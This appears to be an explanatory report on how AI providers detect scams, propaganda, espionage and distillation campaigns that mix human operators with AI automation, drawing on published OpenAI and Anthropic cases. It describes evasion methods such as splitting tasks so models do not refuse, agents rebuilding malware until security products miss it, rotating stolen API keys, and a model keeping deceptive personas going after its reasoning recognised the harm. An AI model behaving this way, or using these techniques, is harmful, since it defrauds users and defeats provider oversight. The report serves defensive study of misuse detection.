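# Detecting misuse of AI models by operations that mix human operators and automation

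## What a hybrid operation is and what a provider can see of it

Fraud rings, propaganda teams and hacking groups use the same commercial AI models as everyone else. The companies that offer the models, called providers in this report, try to find and close these groups' accounts. A provider offers its model through a chat product, where a person types, or through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests without anyone typing. Organised abuse sometimes uses both at once.

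OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, which the company named Date Bait, that very likely operated from Cambodia. Social media ads led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman he was looking for, then passed him to Telegram. There, human staff used ChatGPT and other automation to help talk him into larger and larger payments.

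A hybrid operation is a coordinated abusive effort in which people and automated systems each do part of the work. The people who run it or work in it are its operators. "Hybrid" describes the whole effort, so an individual account need not involve both people and automation. In one such operation, Date Bait, OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer's account. A reviewer who saw only one of the ChatGPT accounts might have found a person asking for translations, and a reviewer who saw only the API customer might have found a business with a chatbot, which is very common.

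### From a typed prompt to an unattended agent

The division of labour between people and software varies widely. In the simplest arrangement, a person types every request and copies every reply by hand. Other operators decide what to ask but leave the repetitive work to a script, for instance when two hundred messages need the same translation. In other operations, the script runs by itself and a person supervises it, reading some of the output and dealing with the cases it cannot handle. The most automated arrangement is an unattended agent, a model that plans and carries out a chain of steps with software tools while nobody watches.

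Which tasks operators automate depends on what is cheap to automate, and that has changed. *Social Bots* (2017), a study that ran 30 of its own bots on Twitter, argued that the most cost-efficient design automated a bot's behaviour and left people to steer the content and the conversations. Language models have since made the writing cheap to automate too. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes political campaigns that reverse this division of labour. An app sends each supporter a different AI-written message, and the supporter posts it under their own name with a couple of taps.

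Hacking groups have come closest to running their operations without people. In most of the hacking operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI agents carried out or directed the scouting of targets, the break-ins and the copying of data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. One espionage group had agents check whether security products recognised its malware and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they show how far automation can go but very little about how common it is.

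### The cyborg account

Researchers found this mixture on Twitter long before language models could write a passable message. In 2010 Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, used the word "cyborg" for any account that was a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot". In their typical case, which was harmless, someone registers an account, sets a program to post items from a news feed while they are away, and returns occasionally to talk to friends. Many cyborgs belonged to companies whose software posted most of the messages and whose employees answered customers. Cyborgs posted more than purely human or purely automated accounts.

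The definition didn't specify how much automation makes a person a cyborg, or how much human intervention makes a bot one. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, complained that nobody had settled this. They asked whether the term covers a person who schedules posts with TweetDeck, a widely used tool for managing Twitter accounts, or the BBC, if its account posts automatically and an editor checks it occasionally. They also pointed to "clickworkers", badly paid people who follow orders to like and share posts by hand, as a bot would do automatically.

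Gorwa and Guilbeault's typology of the things people call bots ends with cyborgs. The other types are crawlers and scrapers, which index or copy web pages; chatbots, which converse; spambots, often hijacked computers that send junk mail; social bots, which run accounts on social networks; and sockpuppets or trolls, false identities that people control by hand. Gorwa and Guilbeault recommended asking how each system works, what it can do, and how people use it and with what effect on society, because they did not think any list of types would be enough to decide policy. They thought the question about use mattered most for policy. An anti-corruption campaign and a foreign government can use the same software, so a ban on it would affect both.

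Ng, Robertson and Carley (2024), in *Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media*, tried to estimate what share of Twitter accounts were cyborgs. They ran a bot detector repeatedly over the same accounts and counted how often each one flipped between "bot" (a score of 0.70 or more) and "human". They classed an account as a cyborg if it flipped at least three times and its score changed by a large amount on average. Among accounts active throughout the study period, 15.85 percent of those discussing the coronavirus and 21.36 percent of those discussing the 2020 US election were cyborgs. These percentages depend heavily on the method, since the researchers set their cut-offs at the 75th percentile of the accounts they had, and a different detector would produce different flips. More useful here is their finding that the cyborgs mostly served to publicize public figures and activists.

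The threshold matters less for a provider than it did for this research, because an operation can be hybrid without containing a single cyborg account. Kunst and colleagues similarly define propaganda by the hub that issues the messages, since the people who post them may never automate anything.

### Automated, coordinated, abusive

Much confusion about these operations comes from conflating three questions: whether an account is automated, whether it is coordinated with others, and whether it is abusive. Answering one does not answer the others. An account is abusive, in the sense used here, if its owner uses it for something harmful that the provider forbids, such as fraud.

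Lawful users also combine human work with automation, so automation alone does not prove misuse. A software developer might discuss a bug with a chat model in the morning and leave a script to send ten thousand API requests overnight, which is as much a mixture of person and machine as anything in Date Bait. A newsroom does the same when it schedules its posts and has an editor reply to readers. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 papers on social media bots and found that automatic news posting was the harmless use researchers mentioned most often.

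Automation does not reveal coordination either. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) measured how far any two of the 10,782 Twitter users who retweeted most had retweeted the same messages, giving more weight to obscure ones. This measure of coordination had almost no correlation with scores from Botometer, a bot detector. The result is weakened because bot detectors make many errors and people who share a cause may retweet the same messages without having agreed on anything. Still, the most tightly coordinated groups were small ones that included women campaigning over their state pension age and opponents of a tax called the loan charge, so a rule that treated strong coordination as evidence of bots would have flagged these campaigners.

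Abuse can also occur without coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of one person with one fake account. It also notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling harmful coordination from harmless.

Whether an operation counts as "harmful" depends on whose rules apply. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024) recounts how teenagers on TikTok organised in June 2020 to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa they did not intend to attend, which left embarrassing rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them under its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Platforms also disagree about state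 propaganda. Google and Twitter took down accounts of Spamouflage, a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong democracy movement, while Reddit found the campaign's posts poor and one-sided but within Reddit's rules.

Misuse is also hard for a model provider to detect because most of the individual requests are unremarkable. The Date Bait staff asked ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, to help update a website and to analyse accounts. Even the text of a scam is weak evidence by itself, because the person who pastes it in may be the intended victim. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. For such reasons, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) emphasises patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges (single requests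 and the model's replies).

### What a provider can and cannot see

A pattern of behaviour consists of signals, which are observable features of an account that change the probability that it belongs to an abusive operation. The table compares the data that model providers and social media platforms can use to find signals.

| | Model provider | Social platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details (email, phone number, name) | Yes | Yes |
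| Payment details | For paying customers | Mainly for advertisers |
| Network address | Yes | Yes |
| Device and browser | In the chat product, rarely through the API | Yes |
| Times of activity | Every request | Every login and post |
| How someone produced a text | Yes, if its own model helped and it stores the content | No |
| Where the text went and who answered | No | Yes, on its own service |

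Several of these entries are less reliable than they look. An API request normally comes from the customer's server, so the network address is that server's, and the server may handle requests for thousands of end users. Some customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps records about their exchanges but not the content. Sign-up and payment details can identify the wrong person. In one intrusion that Anthropic investigated, attackers stole a victim's API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

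When users hide their network address, a provider may still be able to infer their location from other records. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts that drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The users connected through VPNs, services that hide a customer's real network address. But they wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, where a Hong Kong firm would normally use traditional ones, and they were active mostly during mainland business hours. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. The social platforms and email services further along would not have had the prompts or the activity times in the same form.

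The provider can't see what happens to text after an operator copies it out of the chat window or a script sends it on. In the Date Bait case, OpenAI couldn't see the Telegram conversations or the bank transfers, so it estimated the damage mainly from what the scammers pasted into ChatGPT. Those inputs suggested that the scammers were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. The provider also could not have predicted from the text how many people would see it. In a Russian-linked propaganda case, some posts from one generated batch drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI thought the difference was more likely due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them than to the text.

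Operators can also take the work to another model. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, which OpenAI learned only because the same user later brought in status reports for editing.

A social platform, by contrast, can see how a post spreads and which accounts push it, but if the instruction and drafting happened elsewhere, five thousand differently worded posts from real people look much like public opinion. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places AI companies between the email and internet services an operation needs to get started and the platforms where its finished work appears.

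Companies' different views of an operation are most useful when combined. In August 2024 Microsoft published a set of web domains that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation. OpenAI used them to find related ChatGPT accounts, and found that the same people were generating posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared this finding, and Meta, which owns Instagram, connected the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted Scotland, a link nobody had made publicly before. More recently, a lead from WhatsApp started the investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which again concerned a group in Cambodia.

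Outside researchers see less than either kind of company. Gorwa and Guilbeault noted that academics have no access to network addresses, sign-in emails or browser fingerprints (combinations of settings that make a browser recognisable), and that nearly all bot research therefore used public data from Twitter. A provider that wants to borrow from this research has those private records but lacks the public posts on which the researchers built their methods.

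### How to measure a detector

Whatever signals a provider uses, it will miss some abusive accounts and flag some innocent ones. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to abusive operations. It differs from the share of accounts that are bots, because many bots are harmless and many abusive accounts have a human operator. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) cites earlier studies that put the share of bots at 9 to 15 percent of social media accounts. Recall is the share of abusive accounts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. When the base rate is low, precision can be poor even if the false positive rate is small.

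## How operations divide work between people and machines

The traces an operation leaves in a provider's records depend on which jobs its people do themselves and which they automate. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough cases of romance fraud, propaganda and hacking to compare how operators make that choice.

### Date Bait's sales floor

Staff at Date Bait, the Cambodian romance scam, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an invented dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, then paid to show them to Indonesian men interested in things like golf, yachts and fine dining. When a man clicked, a chatbot sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code, so staff did not have to talk to him before he got there.

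OpenAI found that staff using ChatGPT worked on Telegram alongside automation that ran through the API. "Receptionists" made the conversation more romantic and explicit and directed the man they were targeting to a dating platform, which showed AI-generated announcements of prizes won by fictitious customers. Once they had built some trust, they passed him to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "tasks", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. Finally, the staff invented a large fee, which they called the "kill". When he had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and marked the case closed.

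The operation tracked the performance of its Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team departments. ChatGPT produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill value" in rupiah, but the scammers worked out that value themselves. People and software therefore took turns and also shared individual steps, with the model writing the text and a person deciding how much to demand.

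### Dating apps with mostly artificial users

OpenAI considered Date Bait's combination of typed prompts and an automated chatbot unusual for a scam. Two months after OpenAI published the case, an app studio in China, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001, was automating the kind of conversations that Date Bait's staff had conducted by hand. The studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human.

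Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of about two per second. These figures are more reliable than those for Date Bait because Anthropic could count the traffic on its own service, while the Date Bait figures are based on what the scammers typed.

About a quarter of the profiles in each user's feed belonged to real people the studio had recruited as gig workers. They appeared on live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude could not do. The automated personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video. If three profiles deflected a suspicious user's requests, a fourth might still appear on a video call and convince the user that the app was genuine.

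Software also wrote some of the human workers' messages. When a user matched with a worker, a small model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one. The tap stopped any automatic reply Claude was about to send, which suggests that Claude was set up to answer for the workers as well. The studio paid the workers per message, per video call and per follow-back. A third model produced images for the profiles, and the studio's own software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

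No single exchange revealed the fraud. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and users paid outside these exchanges, by buying coins in the app to send more messages. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed a serious illness, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

### A shared agent and an approval committee

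Propaganda teams have less need for a person to appear live, and the people in the operation GTG-84006 worked mainly as editors. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the movement's political front. They shared an AI agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude.

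Each workspace on the agent's platform had long-term memory files, which carried instructions from one session to the next. Over time, the operators filled them with banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One operator added the movement's founding doctrine so that others could reuse it. These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session. Human correctors and managers then reviewed the content, and a committee approved it.

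The memory files also replaced some human supervision. The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, yet every workspace followed the same playbook. Anthropic thought the accounts were probably centrally directed but could not verify to what extent. It noted across its published propaganda cases that people working from such a central setup did not need to coordinate with, or even know, one another.

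In the operation's most intrusive work, the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A committee can read an article before publication, but approving every line of a chat would be very slow, so people probably reviewed these conversations less closely.

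### Approving each attack or maintaining the procedure

Hackers have handed longer stretches of work to machines. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a handful of them. An operator gave a target to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which scanned the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and reported back. The operator then approved the attack. The operator also gave approval before the agent used stolen passwords to move deeper into the network, and again before it settled which data to take.

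In Anthropic's two worked examples, the operator spent far less time on approvals than Claude spent on the work. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If the operator's shortest times go with Claude's shortest and the longest with the longest, the operator worked for 3 to 6 percent as long as Claude. Anthropic put the human share of the effort at 10 to 20 percent for the whole campaign. That higher share presumably includes work outside the two examples, such as choosing targets and checking results. Results needed checking because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

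The Russian-speaking group GTG-20006, whose malware-rebuilding agents appeared in the previous section, divided the work differently. Its operator mainly edited "skills", which are saved sets of instructions that guide Claude Code through a task. Separate automated workflows registered web domains, set up servers for fraudulent emails, sent the emails and checked for successful break-ins. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens, which keep a user logged in, and copied victims' cloud storage with nobody present. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

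Anthropic also lists this group among those in which a person made each targeting decision. The two descriptions are compatible if the operator picked a target, started a workflow and then focused more on the workflow than on the victim. In the Chinese campaign, every new victim required its own set of approvals, so the operator's workload grew with the number of victims. GTG-20006 could write a procedure once and reuse it until something broke. Two groups are too few to establish a trend, and a cautious state agency may prefer approvals however good its agents are. But the comparison shows that "human oversight" can mean either approving steps or maintaining the automation.

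### Operations that still run on staff

In many scam centres, people still do much of the talking. In July 2026, OpenAI reported publicly on a Cambodian network it had investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. The network operated in or around the border city of Poipet. Its staff posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers, sometimes combining several of these roles in one scam. They used ChatGPT to create personas, translate and write messages, and forge documents such as passports and stock-purchase confirmations.

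The operators also used the model to recruit and manage workers. OpenAI found records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish any individual worker's circumstances, but some of the people behind these accounts may have been victims of trafficking, which complicates any decision to report them to the police.

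*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar, who posed online as a 28-year-old Singaporean named Ella. He told Kinetz that he usually kept up conversations with over 100 people per shift, using dozens of false profiles. His software used American companies' AI models. Supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month, or roughly 1,700 new targets a day. Most of those conversations can hardly have gone beyond a few messages, but no one could have reached so many people by typing alone.

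The largest staff in these cases belongs to a government. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". One report described 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI inferred that the operation employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. According to the reports, the teams used AI, mostly Chinese models run on their own computers, to monitor and profile targets, translate, and write content.

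People did the jobs that involved judgement or physical presence. According to the reports, operators provoked a dissident into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Others put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if local people had made them. Some posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. These efforts were not particularly efficient. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 of which drew more than 300 shares or comments.

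Staffed operations also automate their work one task at a time. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists who asked ChatGPT for code to automate their logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. They also used it for small clerical tasks, such as extracting usernames and formatting data for worksheets.

### How far to trust the published cases

Apart from Koorimannil's account, this evidence comes from two companies describing user accounts they caught, and they probably catch careless operators more easily. One Date Bait user, for example, asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Operations with more careful staff may last longer and look different. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's preference for notable and new cases probably makes operations look more automated than they usually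 are.

Each company also sees only the work that passes through its own models, so the human share can look smaller or larger than it was. Anthropic estimated the human share of the Chinese espionage campaign from the pace and pattern of requests to Claude. If the operators spent days choosing targets in meetings, or analysed the stolen data with other tools, the human share was larger than the estimate. In the "cyber special operations", the human share was probably smaller than it appears, because the Chinese models ran on local machines and OpenAI saw little of the automation directly. Operators also change providers. OpenAI once learned from an Anthropic report that a propaganda operation Anthropic had closed was run by an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

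Many of the figures come from the operators' own messages. Operators have reasons to exaggerate, so their status reports to superiors are poor evidence of how well the work is going. One Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly to write such reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could match some of the Chinese operators' claims to public posts, including a rare hashtag, but it could not confirm the number of staff.

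Research that does not depend on providers' records supports the broad picture, at least for romance fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews conducted between 2022 and 2025 with 145 insiders from scam compounds, mostly low-level workers who had survived trafficking, along with 30 managers, money launderers and other senior people. It divides the scam into three stages. In the "Hook", workers contact many people and drop the unpromising ones. In the "Line", scammers build trust over weeks or months, and in the "Sinker", they take the money through a fake investment platform.

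In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages, following scripts that they often copied and pasted. The other 13 percent, around 40 people, handled the Sinker, strategy, money laundering and technology. Once a worker had won a victim's trust, the rules required them to pass the victim to a senior colleague. Compounds had therefore separated routine conversation from collecting money even where they used people for both, which made the conversation easy to automate.

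### Why a mixture costs less

Across these cases, machines tend to do the high-volume work, the translation, and the tasks that must continue overnight or between sessions. People tend to choose the targets, handle unusual cases and money, and provide any proof that a real person is there. For example, in a scheme to win remote jobs under false identities, which OpenAI described in June 2025, the operators tried to automate the résumés but recruited people in North America to run laptops for them. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had a front organisation with real employees in Latin America. Bot Mutiny reports that these employees did not know they were working for a Russian group.

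Cost explains much of this pattern. Let *h* be the cost of having a person do a task and *m* the cost of having a machine do it. Let *p* be the additional chance that the machine fails, and *L* the money the operation loses when it does. Automation pays when

*m* + *p* × *L* < *h*.

For an opening message, *L* is close to zero, because a clumsy one loses only one of thousands of strangers. Near the final payment, *L* is almost everything the operation hoped to earn from that victim, so even a small risk of failure justifies paying a person.

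A hypothetical scam shows the size of the effect. Suppose it contacts 10,000 people, and the routine messages with each person take a worker 50 minutes. One in a hundred people reaches the final stage, which takes two hours of work and yields $1,000. Labour costs $5 an hour, and software does any task for a tenth of what a worker would cost. Software handles the routine messages as well as people do, but loses a fifth of the payments when it handles the final stage.

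| Arrangement | Labour | Software | Lost payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $42,700 | $0 | $0 | $42,700 |
| Software does everything | $0 | $4,300 | $20,000 | $24,300 |
| Software chats, people collect | $1,000 | $4,200 | $0 | $5,200 |

Combining people and software costs about an eighth as much as using only people, and the $1,000 spent on labour saves $20,000 in payments. The advantage disappears if software becomes as good as people at the last stage, or if it is so bad at the first stage that few victims reach the last.

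The evidence roughly supports the assumption that software costs a tenth as much as human labour. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) ran romance scams in a simulated online environment and compared the cost of AI agents with that of scam-centre labour. Medium-sized models with openly available weights, which anyone can run without a provider, cut the cost by more than 90 percent. Very small models could not run the scam by themselves, and the safeguards of the most advanced models remained effective.

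That last result seems to conflict with GTG-15001, in which Claude ran thousands of deceptive personas. The division of labour may explain the difference. An agent running a whole scam has to handle the request for money, whereas the dating personas only had to chat because the app did the charging. The Chinese espionage group exploited the same weakness by giving Claude small technical tasks that looked like legitimate security testing. Splitting the work can therefore help an operation avoid refusals as well as spend less on wages.

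GTG-15001 also shows that people do not always handle the money. Its users paid in small amounts through the app, so a failed sale cost very little and nobody had to negotiate. The formula predicts both this arrangement and Date Bait's, in which staff kept control of a single large demand for money tailored to one man.

A compound that holds its workers in debt and fines them for missing quotas pays less for labour than an ordinary employer would, so it has less incentive to replace them with machines. But it must house, guard and feed them in buildings that the police can raid. Gressel and colleagues consider this dependence on people expensive and increasingly vulnerable, though they note that the syndicates already make large profits and may see little reason to reorganise.

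### Where the line is moving in 2026

Routine conversation is the clearest case of work passing to machines. To test whether a model could do it well enough, Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat for a week with a human operator and an AI agent, who they believed were both human. The participants trusted the agent more and complied with 46 percent of its requests, compared with 18 percent of the human's. The sample is small, and chatting with a stranger in a study is safer than sending one money, but the experiment covered the stages that occupied 87 percent of the staff in the Myanmar division.

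Operations are also starting to automate part of the work of checking AI results, which slowed the Chinese espionage campaign in 2025. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties had subordinate agents vet the findings of several AI models. According to Anthropic, this one person gained access to the internal systems of at least 14 organisations. A separate hacking group retested its agents' findings to see whether the access worked before adding them to a report.

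Operators have also begun to let software choose some of their targets. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, entered an initial set of industries and let an automated scan add new targets after each round. The hackers still did hands-on work during intrusions, and they chose to focus it on victims inside China, although the scans ranged much more widely.

Operations have automated less of the work of proving that someone is a real person. GTG-15001 still needed paid workers for live video in April 2026. Scam compounds already use face-altering software for some of the rare video calls their victims insist on, and brief human stand-ins for others, so the need for people on live video may shrink as the software improves. A laptop at a North American address or an employee in Latin America will be harder to replace with software.

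Anthropic expects automation to make it profitable to hack targets that once earned too little to justify a skilled person's time, because it lowers the cost of each attempt and leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged. The same operators can then attempt many more targets and give each one less attention. However, harm does not rise in proportion to automation. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported, a person directed every step.

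## How operations obtain accounts

Every operation described so far reached a model through accounts, and providers keep records and impose bans account by account. This is not enough against organised abuse, because an actor may control many accounts or share one with others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that controlled more than 20,000 Claude accounts at once. In a later investigation, Anthropic found a single account that carried requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

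Operators can register accounts in bulk, steal credentials from real customers, or buy access from a reseller relay, an unauthorised service that passes many customers' requests to a model through its own accounts. The method affects what the provider sees, whose name is on the activity, and whether a ban cuts off someone who did nothing wrong.

### Registering accounts in bulk

An operator who registers many accounts builds an account pool, a stock of accounts that one party controls and uses interchangeably. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 automated most of this work. Its software filled in sign-up forms on exchanges and marketplaces, read the confirmation emails and went through the identity-verification steps. A commercial service solved the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The group then stored the accounts until it needed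 them.

A pool of accounts looks to a provider like many new customers. Each account has its own email address and often its own payment card, and each may connect through a different home internet connection. The names are invented or belong to victims of card or identity theft. Closing one of these accounts rarely hurts a legitimate user, but it removes only one of the operator's many accounts.

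### Pool sizes in the distillation campaigns

The best measurements of account pools come from cases of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects to competitors covertly collecting Claude's answers on a large scale. It also does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that wants those answers has to use accounts that hide its identity.

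In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The labs bought access from commercial proxy services, which spread the traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms and replaced each banned account with a new one. One of these services, a network of more than 20,000 accounts, mixed the labs' distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

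Anthropic published larger figures in September 2026. The table lists the four companies for which it reported account counts. These counts often cover a shorter period or only part of the campaign.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
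| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's first pool of accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a pool may serve more than one organisation.

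The number of requests per account varied widely. At Alibaba's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts over ten days, or about six per account per day. Many people who use a chatbot at work send more than that. An operator with enough accounts can keep the number of requests from each one as low as it likes. A limit on daily requests would have caught Alibaba's accounts, along with many ordinary API customers, but missed all of Moonshot's.

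Anthropic had given a different count for Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. It said that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two counts should not be added together.

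These campaigns are more automated than most hybrid operations. Engineers decide which of Claude's abilities to copy, and they adjust the software when it stops working, but the software sends the requests. A romance scam whose staff chat with a few hundred people does not need thousands of accounts. The campaigns show how large a pool of accounts a well-funded organisation can assemble and how fast it can replace one, but they are a poor guide to the size of a typical operation.

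The accusations are also contested, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report when Bloomberg asked, and that DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the letter in June. That article quoted Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Anthropic's September report identifies SenseTime as a buyer of other people's exchanges with Claude.

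On September 9, the day before Anthropic's report came out, China's Ministry of Commerce called similar allegations from US agencies groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, researchers outside the Chinese government and the accused companies also saw a lack of evidence for US claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's February disclosure had met with scepticism too, partly because the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

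The pool sizes depend on Anthropic having grouped the accounts correctly, which nobody outside the company can check without its records. Much of this argument is about whether distillation is wrong and how much it contributed to the Chinese models, which doesn't affect the sizes. The 5,380 accounts would still be a pool if a reseller controlled them and Moonshot was only its customer.

### Stealing keys from real customers

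An operator who steals an API key does not need to register an account. Anthropic lists three benefits for the thief: they can resell the key, the owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. In the cases it described, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems without breaking into Anthropic's own.

The key mentioned earlier, which attackers used for about three weeks, belonged to a victim of GTG-50014. Anthropic uses this label for hackers it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. With the stolen key, the hackers broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit. To find more credentials, one member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

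GTG-50029, the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, relied on stolen keys for a month. They wrote a program that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them, and rotated requests among the ones that worked. The attack traffic was therefore mixed with the legitimate owners' traffic.

Rotating requests among stolen keys makes misuse much harder to detect from traffic volume. Suppose an attacker needs 2,000 requests a day and each stolen key belongs to a business that normally sends 1,000. Using a single key would triple that customer's traffic overnight, while spreading the requests over 40 keys would raise each customer's traffic by 5 percent, which is well within the normal variation of many businesses. The content may still look out of place, for example if requests about breaking into servers come from a shop's customer-service key, but the provider can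 notice this only if it can read the requests.

Sign-up checks don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen API key, because the account's owner passed them honestly, perhaps years earlier. The account has a real company behind it and a payment history. If the provider bans the account, the company's product may stop working while the attacker switches to another key. Revoking the stolen key and warning the owner does less damage, but the provider must first recognise that two parties are using the account.

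Some attackers have automated the switch to stolen keys. GTG-50020 tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys for several providers' models. From then on, the group used those keys instead of its own to attack the vendor and other targets. It then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

### Buying access from a relay

A reseller that runs a relay forwards its customers' requests to the provider from its own account. The provider sees the reseller's server and whatever name the reseller signed up with. It does not see the customers, although it may be able to tell from the requests that there are several.

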